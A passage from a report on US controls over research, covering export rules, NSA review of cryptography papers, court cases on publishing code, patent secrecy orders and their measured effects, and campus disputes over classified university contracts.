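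The committee also wanted officials to judge a foreign researcher's likely loyalties from a wider range of facts, including country of birth, earlier residence and past conduct. This was a more reasonable version of the Inspector General's idea, since birthplace would be only one fact among several. But it would have given officials more discretion, and universities would have found decisions harder to predict than under a test based on one passport.

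In 2008 the Commerce Department asked for public comments on a shorter list and on the wider test of loyalty, and set up a standing committee to advise on emerging technologies. It kept the existing rule and continued to judge foreign researchers by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

### The conviction of J. Reece Roth

J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, was an expert on plasmas, which are electrically charged gases. He worked as a subcontractor for a local company that had an Air Force contract to develop plasma devices to control airflow over the wings of military drones. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data from the project. In 2006 he also took project material to China, although the university's export control officer had warned him that the rules covered it.

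A jury convicted Roth in September 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and violations of the Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind the ITAR. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison. On appeal, he argued that the arms list did not cover the data and that the law required prosecutors to prove he knew it did. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Roth* (2011). It ruled that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data were on the list.

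Roth's case shows that a project does not count as fundamental research just because it is done at a university with graduate students. The Air Force was paying to develop a military device under a contract subject to export controls. The plasma physics behind the device could have appeared in ordinary journals, but the exclusion covered only work whose results Roth was free to publish.

Roth's case is a weaker guide for ordinary laboratories, because he had received a specific warning and because the arms rules lack the EAR's lenient definition of "use". A professor who honestly misjudged whether sharing a fermenter manual required a license would be in a much stronger position, at least against a criminal charge.

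### The definitions of 2016

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote several of the rule's central terms in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which took effect that September. The old definition of "release" included visual inspection of American equipment and facilities by foreigners, which, read literally, could have covered a laboratory tour. Under the new definition, an inspection counts only if it actually reveals controlled technology or source code.

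Seeing a machine briefly is therefore not necessarily a release, and neither is being able to open a file. The Chinese student can walk past the fermenter every day without an export taking place. If a colleague opens a confidential design file and explains it to the student, the university has to return to the four questions. Commerce also clarified that whoever uses a password to obtain controlled data causes the release, so a hacking victim has not exported the stolen files.

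The new definition of fundamental research keeps NSDD-189's test of customary publication and adds that researchers must not have accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". It no longer mentions basic or applied work. In 2004 neither officials nor universities had been able to tell the inspectors clearly where applied research ended and development began, and most had just asked whether they could publish.

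Commerce also stopped setting separate conditions for universities, federal laboratories and companies, except where federal laboratories review their own scientists' papers. A company that intends to publish its research, and is free to do so, can therefore use the exclusion on the same terms as a university. If it decides to keep a result secret, that result becomes subject to the EAR.

The 2016 rule also codified the test of most recent citizenship or permanent residency, which had previously been policy. Four commenters raised problems with deemed exports, especially the difficulty of determining whether someone is a permanent resident of a foreign country. Commerce agreed that the comments had merit but left the problem for later.

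One commenter argued that the government could restrict research it had funded only by classifying it. In 2010, Ashton Carter had told the armed services much the same about fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the comment was "incorrect", because the EAR allowed it to control unclassified technology for national security, foreign policy or other reasons. The bureau's example was government-funded research that fails the exclusion's conditions on prepublication review. An agency that writes such a review into a contract can therefore bring unclassified research under export controls without having to justify classifying it.

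## Research the government did not pay for: cryptography and the First Amendment

The deemed-export rule limits who may receive controlled technology but does not cover published research. In the late 1970s, the NSA wanted to keep some research in cryptography, the science of codes, from being published. University scientists and companies were inventing powerful ciphers without access to government secrets. Some of the scientists had NSF grants, but the NSA had neither paid for their work nor supplied the ideas, so classification was of little use to the agency.

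### Codes with a public key

In older ciphers, the sender and recipient share a secret key, which they must exchange safely before they can communicate. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way to avoid this exchange in 1976. As van Oorschot explains in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*, their paper introduced public-key cryptography and a method for agreeing on a secret over a line that others may be tapping.

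The method needs only simple arithmetic. Two people openly choose a prime number, say 23, and a base, say 5. One secretly picks the number 6, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The other secretly picks 15, does the same and sends 19. The first person then raises 19 to the power 6, and the second raises 8 to the power 15. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 2, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper who has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19 must work out one of the secret numbers. This is easy with small numbers, but with numbers hundreds of digits long it was far beyond the computers of the 1970s.

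In public-key encryption, a recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised such a system, RSA, in 1977. They offered their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and received 7,000 requests, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014).

Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the NSA feared foreign governments might adopt ciphers it could not break, notice the weaknesses of their existing codes, or find weaknesses in American ones. Some American code machines dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030, so a published discovery could do damage for decades. But too much secrecy could also harm national security, because businesses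 were starting to depend on computers and foreign agents might tamper with unprotected financial data.

### The warning letter of 1977

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published Hellman's papers and planned a symposium at Cornell University that October. He warned that authors and organisers who spread work on cryptography without a licence might be breaking the arms export rules. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from Science discovered that he worked for the NSA. Bobby Inman, who had just become the agency's director, denied that it had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

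The letter alarmed researchers, whether or not the NSA was behind it. Hellman had earlier asked the agency which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. He now consulted Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who concluded that publication was legal but could not be sure how a court would read the arms export law. Schwartz told him that Stanford would defend him, but if he lost, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you".

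Schwartz also thought that a long trial would hurt a graduate student more than a tenured professor. Two students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, therefore stood on the stage at Cornell while Hellman presented their work. The government took no action.

### Pressure through research grants

The NSA had more influence over funding. In *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, Pierce (1984) writes that in 1975 the agency claimed the sole right to fund cryptologic research and tried to stop NSF's grants. NSF's lawyers found no legal basis for the claim. In 1977 NSF agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but said it would not accept unexplained advice against funding.

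This screening missed the most important case, an NSF proposal from Rivest that the NSA reviewed and approved. Rivest later used the money to develop RSA. The proposal's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat", according to an internal NSA history quoted in Stanford Magazine. NSDD-189 later required agencies to decide on classification before making an award. Rivest's grant shows the weakness of deciding so early, since a proposal may not reveal what the research will find.

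In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. He said that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two men ask the NSA for support instead. Adleman protested because he feared that the NSA would classify his work. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the White House decided that both agencies would continue to fund cryptography.

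Adleman got his NSF grant that December, on condition that he report any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided whether to classify them. MIT objected to the same clause in Rivest's award as unnecessary, since it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it circulated them to other experts. Rivest did not get his grant until September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letters.

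### The voluntary review

Inman first tried to get a law restricting cryptographic research along the lines of the Atomic Energy Act. The NSA's history calls the bill "dead on arrival", because Congress and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's controls. Inman then asked the American Council on Education to convene a Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

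The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge the need for secrecy. In 1981 it recommended a trial of the following procedure:

1. The NSA consults the scientific societies and announces which topics it wants to see.
2. An author sends a manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
3. The NSA returns it promptly with any changes, cuts or delays it wants, and explains them as far as it can.
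4. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
5. The author and the journal remain free to ignore the result.

One member, George Davida, dissented. The Patent Office had placed a secrecy order on his encryption device and later withdrawn the order. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge applicable to real systems, and that a voluntary procedure could become the first step toward a compulsory one.

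Wallerstein reports that the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982 and questioned two. By 1984, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, it had handled about 200 and challenged nine. Authors changed six of the nine and withdrew the other three. The NSA objected to fewer than one paper in 20, but these counts do not show whether the changes protected anything that foreign cryptographers did not already know. Wallerstein gives no figures for how long reviews took, but the journal and the NSA read each manuscript at the same time, so the NSA's review need not have delayed papers that drew no objection.

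Accounts differ on how many researchers cooperated. Pierce judged that the system had failed, quoting a 1982 book on the NSA which found that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. But the field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so the 200 submissions by 1984 suggest that many authors did take part. Some may have done so because the NSA had threatened to enforce stricter laws if they didn't.

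The review's end date is also unclear. Inman told Stanford Magazine that it lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. The National Research Council wrote in 1996 that the review was still in effect, that the NSA had asked for few changes, and that there seemed to be no lasting chilling effect on academic research. The procedure may have remained formally in place after most authors had stopped using it.

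Corson's panel doubted that the model would work elsewhere, although the National Academy of Sciences recommended considering it wherever the right conditions existed. Wallerstein described those conditions. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another. The NSA itself used cryptography, so it had experts who could judge the papers, few of which caused it any difficulty. In a field like microelectronics, reviewers would have faced far more papers, and no single agency knew the subject as well. Cryptography lost some of these advantages as it grew.

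The NSA worried about a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough that might slip through while a journal was considering it. A voluntary system is probably weakest in this case, because a researcher with a breakthrough has the most to gain from publishing. Steven Aftergood, who studies government secrecy, told Stanford Magazine that such a researcher is "an interested party".

### Prior restraint and the hydrogen bomb article

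American courts presume that a "prior restraint", an order or licensing rule that stops speech in advance, is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government has more power over people who have agreed to restrictions. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Court held a former CIA officer to his promise to submit his writing for review, although the government did not claim that his book contained classified information.

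In 1979 the government sued The Progressive, a monthly magazine, to stop an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had drawn on public sources, but the Atomic Energy Act's automatic secrecy applies even to information that a private person works out. A federal trial judge in Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped publication while the case continued. He said the Pentagon Papers case was different because Congress had passed a law covering this information and the possible harm was much greater.

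The magazine appealed, but a newspaper published similar information before the appeals court could rule. The government then asked the judge to lift the injunction, and the appeals court dismissed the case. The injunction had delayed the article by about six months but had not kept the information secret.

The case is a weak precedent for the government outside nuclear weapons. The only ruling is a preliminary one by a single trial judge, who relied on a statute about atomic energy. Pierce points out that Congress has authorised prior restraints in only a few narrow areas. Cryptography had no equivalent statute, because Inman's bill had failed.

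### The Justice Department's advice on export rules

The government's other possible basis for stopping publication was the ITAR, the arms export rules that Meyer had cited. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, told President Carter's science adviser that the government could not constitutionally use these rules to make scientists get a licence before disclosing cryptographic ideas they had developed privately.

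The office suggested that the State Department might cure the defect by setting precise standards for licences and by requiring the government to go promptly to court whenever it refused one. The State Department instead tried to narrow the rules. In the Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981), the office applied the new draft to speakers in different positions:

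- **A company that agrees to help a foreign firm acquire arms technology.** The government may require a licence, as the *Edler* court had held in the case of an American aerospace company assisting a French one.
- **A seller who circulates technical data to promote a sale.** The government may require a licence here too, because commercial speech has less protection.
- **A speaker with no foreign connection who has reason to know that the data may go abroad.** A licence requirement is presumptively unconstitutional. A university lecturer would usually fall into this group.

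Three years later, the Department of Justice's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) found that a further draft still raised "serious constitutional questions" and noted that the office had objected to similar proposals for the Commerce Department's rules. When officials threatened ITAR penalties at San Diego in 1982, they were relying on rules that the government's own lawyers had criticised for four years. Their position was stronger than it would have been against Hellman, because the government had employed or funded most of the San Diego authors.

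These opinions did not bind the courts. They also left room for exceptions, such as a "grave and immediate threat to national security".

### Source code in court

Until 1996 the State Department treated most encryption software as a weapon, and companies generally needed its licence to export products with keys longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and 40 bits give about a trillion, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. American companies therefore had difficulty selling strong encryption abroad.

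Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the department in 1995. Government lawyers replied that the government had not used the rules to stop his academic paper and that the rules did not regulate scientific publication. This effectively abandoned the reading in Meyer's letter, but the two sides still disagreed about source code, the form of a program that people write and read.

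In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), U.S. District Judge Marilyn Patel held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. President Clinton had by then ordered control of non-military encryption moved to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 Patel ruled against Commerce's version as well. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case quotes her finding that the rules restrained "the most common expressive activities of scholars", including teaching and publishing, when these involved cryptographic code.

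The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression that the First Amendment protects. The panel ruled two to one on 6 May 1999, according to Barnes Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations* (2003).

This opinion is not binding precedent, although people often cite it as proof that code is speech. The appeals court withdrew it in September 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The rehearing never took place because Commerce rewrote the rules, and the case went back to Patel. Bernstein's *Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* of 2002 challenged the new rules as vague, overbroad and still a prior restraint. Patel dismissed the case in 2003 without ruling on those claims, after government lawyers said they would not enforce several of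 the disputed provisions.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case so he could post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The *Junger Brief* argued that the rules violated academic freedom and lacked judicial safeguards against censorship. A trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that source code mainly performs a function. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

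Unlike the *Bernstein* opinion, *Junger v. Daley* remains a precedent, and it binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. But it gives code only limited protection. The court said judges must also consider what a program does, and that the government may regulate it to serve a substantial interest if the rule restricts no more speech than necessary. Because Commerce had changed the encryption rules, the court returned the case to the trial judge without deciding whether they met this test.

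### The encryption rules of January 2000

Commerce issued the new rules on 14 January 2000. They allowed companies to export mass-market encryption with keys of any length to most countries after one technical review. People could post publicly available source code on the internet without waiting for permission if they sent the government a copy or the web address.

Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, attribute the change to a long struggle between the government and the computer industry, which saw the change as a victory. The lawsuits may have added pressure, but companies also had a strong commercial reason to keep lobbying.

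Inman later told Stanford Magazine that the damage to American intelligence had been less than he feared, because foreign users adopted strong encryption slowly. He also came to share Hellman's worry about unprotected private computers, particularly after thieves stole parts of the F-35 fighter's designs. His judgement is credible because he had led the effort to restrict publication, but outsiders cannot check how much foreign traffic the NSA lost.

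### Questions the courts never decided

*Edler* and *Snepp* allow the government to restrict people who agree to help a foreign buyer or who promise to submit their writing for review. A privately funded scientist who only wants to publish has done neither. No court ruled on whether export law could stop such a scientist's paper, because the government never prosecuted a cryptographer for publishing one. The Justice Department's opinions suggest the government would probably have lost such a case, except perhaps in an emergency.

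*The Progressive* ended before any appeals court decided whether the government can use the Atomic Energy Act to stop a private author who has had no access to secrets from publishing. *Bernstein* and *Junger* ended without a binding decision on whether the government may require a licence for source code, and neither reached the Supreme Court. The *Bernstein* panel had also declined to say whether the First Amendment protects object code, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. That open question matters for later free-speech arguments about AI models.

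## Keeping private inventions secret: patent secrecy orders

The NSA's review of cryptography papers was voluntary, but a cryptographer who applied for a patent was subject to a binding law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. A patent gives its owner a temporary monopoly in exchange for a public description of the invention. A secrecy order suspends both the monopoly and the publication, even if the inventor has never received public funding or had access to classified information.

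### From application to order

The statute, printed in the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, and the Patent Office's manual, USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, set out the procedure:

1. The Patent Office screens applications against lists of sensitive technologies that defence agencies supply.
2. If it thinks disclosure "might" harm national security, it shows the application to the Pentagon, the Energy Department and other designated agencies.
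3. If any of these agencies concludes that disclosure "would" do harm, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order.
4. Examiners with security clearances go on examining the application, but the Office grants no patent while the order lasts.
5. The order expires after a year unless the agency affirms that the national interest still requires it. In wartime or a declared national emergency, it continues without yearly renewal.

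Anyone who knowingly breaks an order risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and may lose all rights to the invention. To stop inventors from avoiding the system, the Act also requires them to get a licence before filing abroad, unless six months have passed since they filed in the United States.

An inventor can ask for a permit to disclose the invention to particular people, or petition to have the secrecy order lifted, for instance because someone has already published the idea. If the petition fails, the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. But according to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the Patent Office forwards petitions to the defence agency that wanted the secrecy, so that agency usually decides them. The Office expects to receive only about five petitions a year to lift an order and 20 to modify one or permit disclosure. Some owners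 may accept secrecy because they work mainly for the military, and others may see little chance of winning.

Orders come in three types. Type 1 covers unclassified technology under export control and still lets the owner sell the invention in the United States, or abroad with an export licence. Type 2 applies the rules for classified information to owners who have a security agreement with the Pentagon. Type 3, for most other cases, forbids any disclosure without the Commissioner's written consent.

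USPTO's *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991) explains that type 3 orders are for information that is sensitive enough to classify but that the government cannot classify because it has no property interest in the invention. The Act therefore lets the government keep some inventions secret that the classification rules do not cover.

Type 1 orders are harder to justify. Their standard comes from a law that lets the Pentagon withhold certain unclassified data it holds, yet the 1991 account acknowledges that the Pentagon was applying the same procedures to private applications. Inventors who want a patent therefore face a middle category between open and secret.

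### How many orders there are

The latest yearly figures cover fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024. The Federation of American Scientists publishes these Patent Office figures in *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
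| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

New orders are still rare. The Patent Office receives about 600,000 applications a year, so it issued roughly one order for every 1,700 applications in 2024. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gave a figure of about 50 orders a year, which fits 2020 but not the years since.

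Secrecy orders tend to stay in place. The government lifted only 81 in these five years, and agencies renew most orders each year, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2017* (2017) noted. The yearly review therefore seems to be a weak check.

The last column counts "John Doe" orders, which cover inventions the government has no property interest in. The zero for 2024 looks odd because agencies issued 102 type 3 orders that year. The Office may have changed how it counts. Most orders apply to inventions developed with government support, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2016* (2016).

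It is also hard to explain why new orders nearly tripled in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2018* pointed out that agencies had not released their current criteria, so outsiders could not tell whether reviewers were becoming stricter or inventions more sensitive. It is unclear, too, how many sensitive applications the screening misses. In August 2025 the Commerce Department's inspector general began an audit of whether the Patent Office reliably identifies them (Ryan 2025, *Audit of USPTO’s Handling of Patent Applications Containing Sensitive Information*).

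When the Federation of American Scientists reported the 2007 figures, it called John Doe orders a "constitutional anomaly" that nobody had successfully challenged in court. An order covers the invention in any form, including a lecture or a journal article, so an inventor who applies for a patent can end up with less freedom to speak than one who never does, though the government could argue that the inventor chose to apply. The Act hardly reaches AI methods that companies keep secret instead of patenting.

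### Davida and the voice scrambler

Two secrecy orders in 1978 drew attention to the Act. One covered an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who later dissented from the plan for voluntary review. One part of the government was trying to suppress work that another had funded, since Davida's patent credits grants from the National Science Foundation, as a reader noted in a comment on Schneier's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*.

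The second order covered the "phasorphone", a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radio invented by Carl Nicolai, William Raike and two others. Time magazine reported that it cost about $100, far less than similar devices, and that the NSA offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work. They refused both, and the agency had their patent blocked.

The government lifted both orders within months, after the inventors protested publicly. The NSA's own history suggests that the case for the second order was weak from the start. According to a passage quoted by readers of Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), neither the agency's research staff nor its communications security staff thought the scrambler should be secret. One senior official, Howard Rosenblum, wrote that it used well-known techniques and it was "too late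 to try to close the door".

Corson's panel later wanted officials to consider whether a rival could get the same knowledge elsewhere. The Act does not explicitly require officials to consider this before they issue a secrecy order, although an inventor can raise it afterwards in a petition.

### The wartime programme as an experiment

The best measurements of the effects of secrecy orders come from the Second World War. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied a programme that Congress started in July 1940. An application became secret as soon as one of four reviewing agencies requested secrecy, and the inventor could not appeal. The Patent Office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. At the peak, they covered more than half of the applications in radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber that eventually became patents. The government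 cancelled nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945, and fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear inventions.

Gross found 8,475 secret applications, about three-quarters of the total, in the archives of three wartime agencies. Of these, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He linked them to records of nearly 2.5 million patents and left out those from the atomic bomb project, which had stayed secret after the war.

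Comparing secret patents directly with open ones would be misleading, because reviewers had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy. On average, later patents cited the secret ones over 50 percent more often than others in the same field and year. Gross therefore used 13,131 patents that officials had reviewed and left open as an additional comparison group. He also used differences in how heavily the orders affected each firm and how long each patent stayed secret.

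### Effects on firms' later patenting

To measure the effect on firms, Gross studied patent owners who were active before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order. He asked whether those with a larger share of secret applications in a field were less likely to patent there after the war, compared with their own record in 1930–34.

The estimates imply that an owner whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than an owner with almost no secret applications. The gap was 30 points in the early 1950s and 25 in the late 1950s. The effect would be half as large for an owner with half its applications secret.

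Small owners, with fewer than 20 patents before the war, had the largest estimated fall, 67 points in 1946–50. The fall was 40 points for owners without contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency that ran much of the wartime research. The study found no clear effect on OSRD's own contractors, perhaps because they had a government customer for their secret inventions.

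Some owners stopped patenting altogether. The estimate is largest for owners that had specialised in one field before the war, but it is also the least convincing, because a supplementary breakdown shows that the more heavily affected specialists had already fallen behind in 1935–39, before any orders existed.

A firm that stops patenting may still be inventing and keeping the results as trade secrets. Gross thought it more likely that firms had actually cut research, because small firms changed most, while large firms would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets. The inference is reasonable, but patent records alone cannot confirm it.

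### Effects on follow-on invention and sales

Because the orders ended together, an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years and one filed in mid-1945 for only a few months. Gross used this difference to test whether longer secrecy discouraged others from building on an invention. He measured this by checking whether any patent through 1979 cited the invention's patent.

Among inventors without OSRD contracts, secret patents filed in 1940 were about 6 percentage points less likely to receive a citation than comparable patents that officials had reviewed and left open, while those filed in 1945 were about 6 points more likely. The 1945 result is roughly what one would expect if officials had chosen the better inventions for secrecy and the secrecy had been too brief to reduce their citations.

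The loss came mostly from patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so other inventors seem to have been slow to pick up these ideas rather than missed them entirely. Gross found no effect for OSRD contractors, who could get permission to share secret work with military suppliers, or for contractors and other inventors combined. The records also omit citations in patents granted before February 1947, although this should affect secret and open patents in the same field and year equally.

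The evidence on sales is more limited. Gross collected 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents and looked for them in the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont. In 1944 the catalogue contained 50 of the 527 terms from open patents and none of the 45 from secret ones. In 1946 it contained 59 of the terms from open patents and one from a secret patent. By 1949 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

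This suggests that secrecy kept some products off the market for a few years. But Du Pont would have listed only four or five of the secret terms even if they had been as common as the others, and the effect weakened in one version of the test that allowed for scanning errors. Another company may also have sold a substitute.

### Whether the secrecy was worth it

The wartime orders appear to have kept information out of print. Gross traced 1,143 new word stems, such as "radar", from patent titles through other patents and millions of digitised books. Before 1945, stems from secret patents spread no faster than the rest, but their use jumped once the orders ended. Wartime censorship and military classification also restricted information, so the orders alone cannot account for this pattern. The study also does not show whether Germany or Japan would have gained anything from the missing patents.

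There is a good argument for such a power. A patent has to describe an invention well enough for a skilled reader to make it, so without the Act the government could end up publishing instructions for a weapon. The programme is also cheap to run. A former commissioner of patents quoted by IPWatchdog said it occupied only a few dozen of the Office's roughly 10,000 employees. The harm to invention overall may have been small even in wartime, because the fields with the most orders grew quickly before, during and after the war, though Gross cautioned that he had no clean comparison group.

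The wartime results are most useful for judging how an order affects a small firm with no government customer. They are a poor guide to the total harm today, because orders are now far rarer and most cover government-supported inventions, whose owners probably resemble the contractors who came through the war unharmed. Type 1 orders also allow sales, and owners can file in 18 allied countries. In the 1940s, by contrast, an American order stopped the cash register maker NCR from pursuing its application in Britain, and the company risked losing its patent rights there.

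For an individual inventor, however, a modern order could be worse than a wartime one, because agencies can renew it indefinitely, whereas most wartime orders ended within five years. Two wartime applications in cryptography did not become patents until 2000, when they probably had little commercial value.

Peacetime evidence also suggests that secrecy hinders follow-on invention. Gross cites a 2020 working paper by Gaétan de Rassenfosse, Gabriele Pellegrino and Emilio Raiteri, who used modern secrecy orders to argue that publishing patents helps later inventors. In 2012, when the Patent Office asked for comments on a congressional idea to extend secrecy orders to inventions important for "economic security", companies warned that firms would lose technical information and move research away from the American patent system. The companies had an interest in the outcome, but their predictions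 fit what small firms had done after 1945.

### Compensation

The Act gives owners a right to compensation for the damage an order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. An older text of the U.S. Code sets out the full procedure. The owner can file a claim from the time the Patent Office finds that it would grant the patent but for the order until six years after the patent issues. The claim goes to the agency that asked for secrecy. If they cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the owner can sue for the rest. An owner who never applied to the agency can sue after receiving the patent. Full-time government employees cannot sue over inventions they made in that employment, and anyone who violates an order may forfeit the claim.

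These terms are fairer than wartime practice, when, Gross found, recipients of secrecy orders could offer their inventions to the government with only a "soft promise" of payment. But the agency that imposed the order makes the first valuation, and a small inventor may have to wait years and then pay for a lawsuit. Damage is also hard to prove for a product that the order kept off the market. The Patent Office does not handle the claims, and its yearly statistics do not show how many owners have sought or received compensation, so they are not evidence that compensation makes up for the loss.

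A court case may also fail because the evidence is secret. In 2026 the government defeated a suit over identification software by invoking the state secrets privilege, according to Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*. That suit alleged patent and copyright infringement, not damage from a secrecy order. But an inventor seeking compensation for a secrecy order could face the same defence, especially if the claim depends on showing how the military used the invention.

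## Whether a university should accept classified work

A university normally does secret research only if it signs a contract, whereas a patent secrecy order can bind an inventor who never agreed to it. In the late 1960s, faculty and students at several leading universities pressed their administrations to stop signing such contracts. Most of these universities gave up some or all of their secret work, for different reasons, and much of the research continued elsewhere.

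### How much secret research universities did

A few laboratories did most of the secret work. MIT ran two of them. The Instrumentation Laboratory designed missile guidance systems, and Lincoln Laboratory worked on radar and air defence. According to Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon*, the two accounted for almost 70 percent of the $176 million that MIT spent on research in fiscal 1969. Some of their work was open, including the navigation system for the Apollo moon missions.

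The University of Michigan ranked fifth among universities in Pentagon contracts. *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* (Rohde, 2026) reports that the university's Willow Run Laboratories, at an airport about 15 miles from Ann Arbor, had a battlefield surveillance contract worth $9 million in 1959 alone. Willow Run did 90 percent of the university's classified projects, according to *'U' officials recommend amended research plan* (Robinson, 1972).

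Stanford held $16.4 million in military contracts in 1969, and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a nonprofit that the university owned, held $28.7 million. According to Leslie's *The Cold War and American Science* (1993), Stanford's electronics laboratories later had to give up only about $2 million in classified contracts. But virtually all of the laboratories' faculty and a third of their students had security clearances. At the University of Pennsylvania, the provost estimated that fewer than 20 of about 800 contracts had caused any dispute over secrecy.

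### Pennsylvania's germ and chemical warfare contracts

Time reported in 1966 that the University of Pennsylvania had an institute that studied crop-killing agents and disabling chemicals. The dispute centred on two secret contracts, Spice Rack for the Air Force and Summit for the Army. Horning (2012), in a guide to the university's archives, writes that faculty members objected that research with unpublished findings violated the university's mission.

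In September 1966 the University of Pennsylvania's administration promised to try to avoid contracts that limited publication. *Pennsylvania University Clarifies Its Policy on Secret Research Contracts* (Schumach, 1966) describes a plan for a faculty committee of eight to review any such contract. The president was expected to heed strong opposition. The university would honor its existing contracts and allow secrecy in a declared national emergency. The provost, David Goddard, said it would have been a grave error to publish research on nuclear fission while Hitler was trying to build a bomb.

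The president, Gaylord Harnwell, then tried to move the two contracts to the University City Science Center, a separate research organisation nearby. Opponents saw the move as a way to keep the contracts under unofficial university control. After a three-day sit-in in 1967, the trustees voted to dissociate the university from both projects, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Changing Times*. In 1970 the university pledged never to accept research agreements that restricted publication or required clearances. When administrators reconsidered that pledge after the attacks of September 2001, Duarte and Rose protested in *A controversial new policy* (2003).

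### Princeton, Columbia and the Institute for Defense Analyses

At Princeton and Columbia the dispute was mainly about sponsorship. Twelve universities sponsored the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which did highly classified studies and got about 95 percent of its contract money from the Pentagon. In March 1968 the Princeton faculty approved a report asking the sponsors to give up responsibility for running the institute. The main complaint, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Vote of Princeton Faculty Could Lead To End of University Ties*, was that Princeton was "lending its good name" to an organisation over which it had little control.

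Columbia's president, Grayson Kirk, sat on IDA's board. He refused to let the faculty vote on withdrawal and instead appointed a committee in January 1968, according to *Institute for Defence Analysis*, an exhibition text. Students seized buildings that April, partly over IDA and partly over Columbia's plan to build a gymnasium in a Harlem park.

IDA's trustees settled the matter in June, at the universities' urging, by ending the requirement that universities have representatives on the board. Academics could still serve as individuals. The American Institute of Physics' *University Ties with Institute for Defense Analyses Ended* (1968) predicted that the institute's work would continue relatively unchanged.

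A Princeton committee under Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, later examined the university's research. According to Princeton University's *Special Committee on Sponsored Research Records*, the committee found no reason to phase out Pentagon research but wanted a stronger review board that could reject unethical projects. It also proposed slowly closing a campus library of classified documents, but the faculty voted to keep access for people with clearances.

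### Stanford's electronics laboratories and research institute

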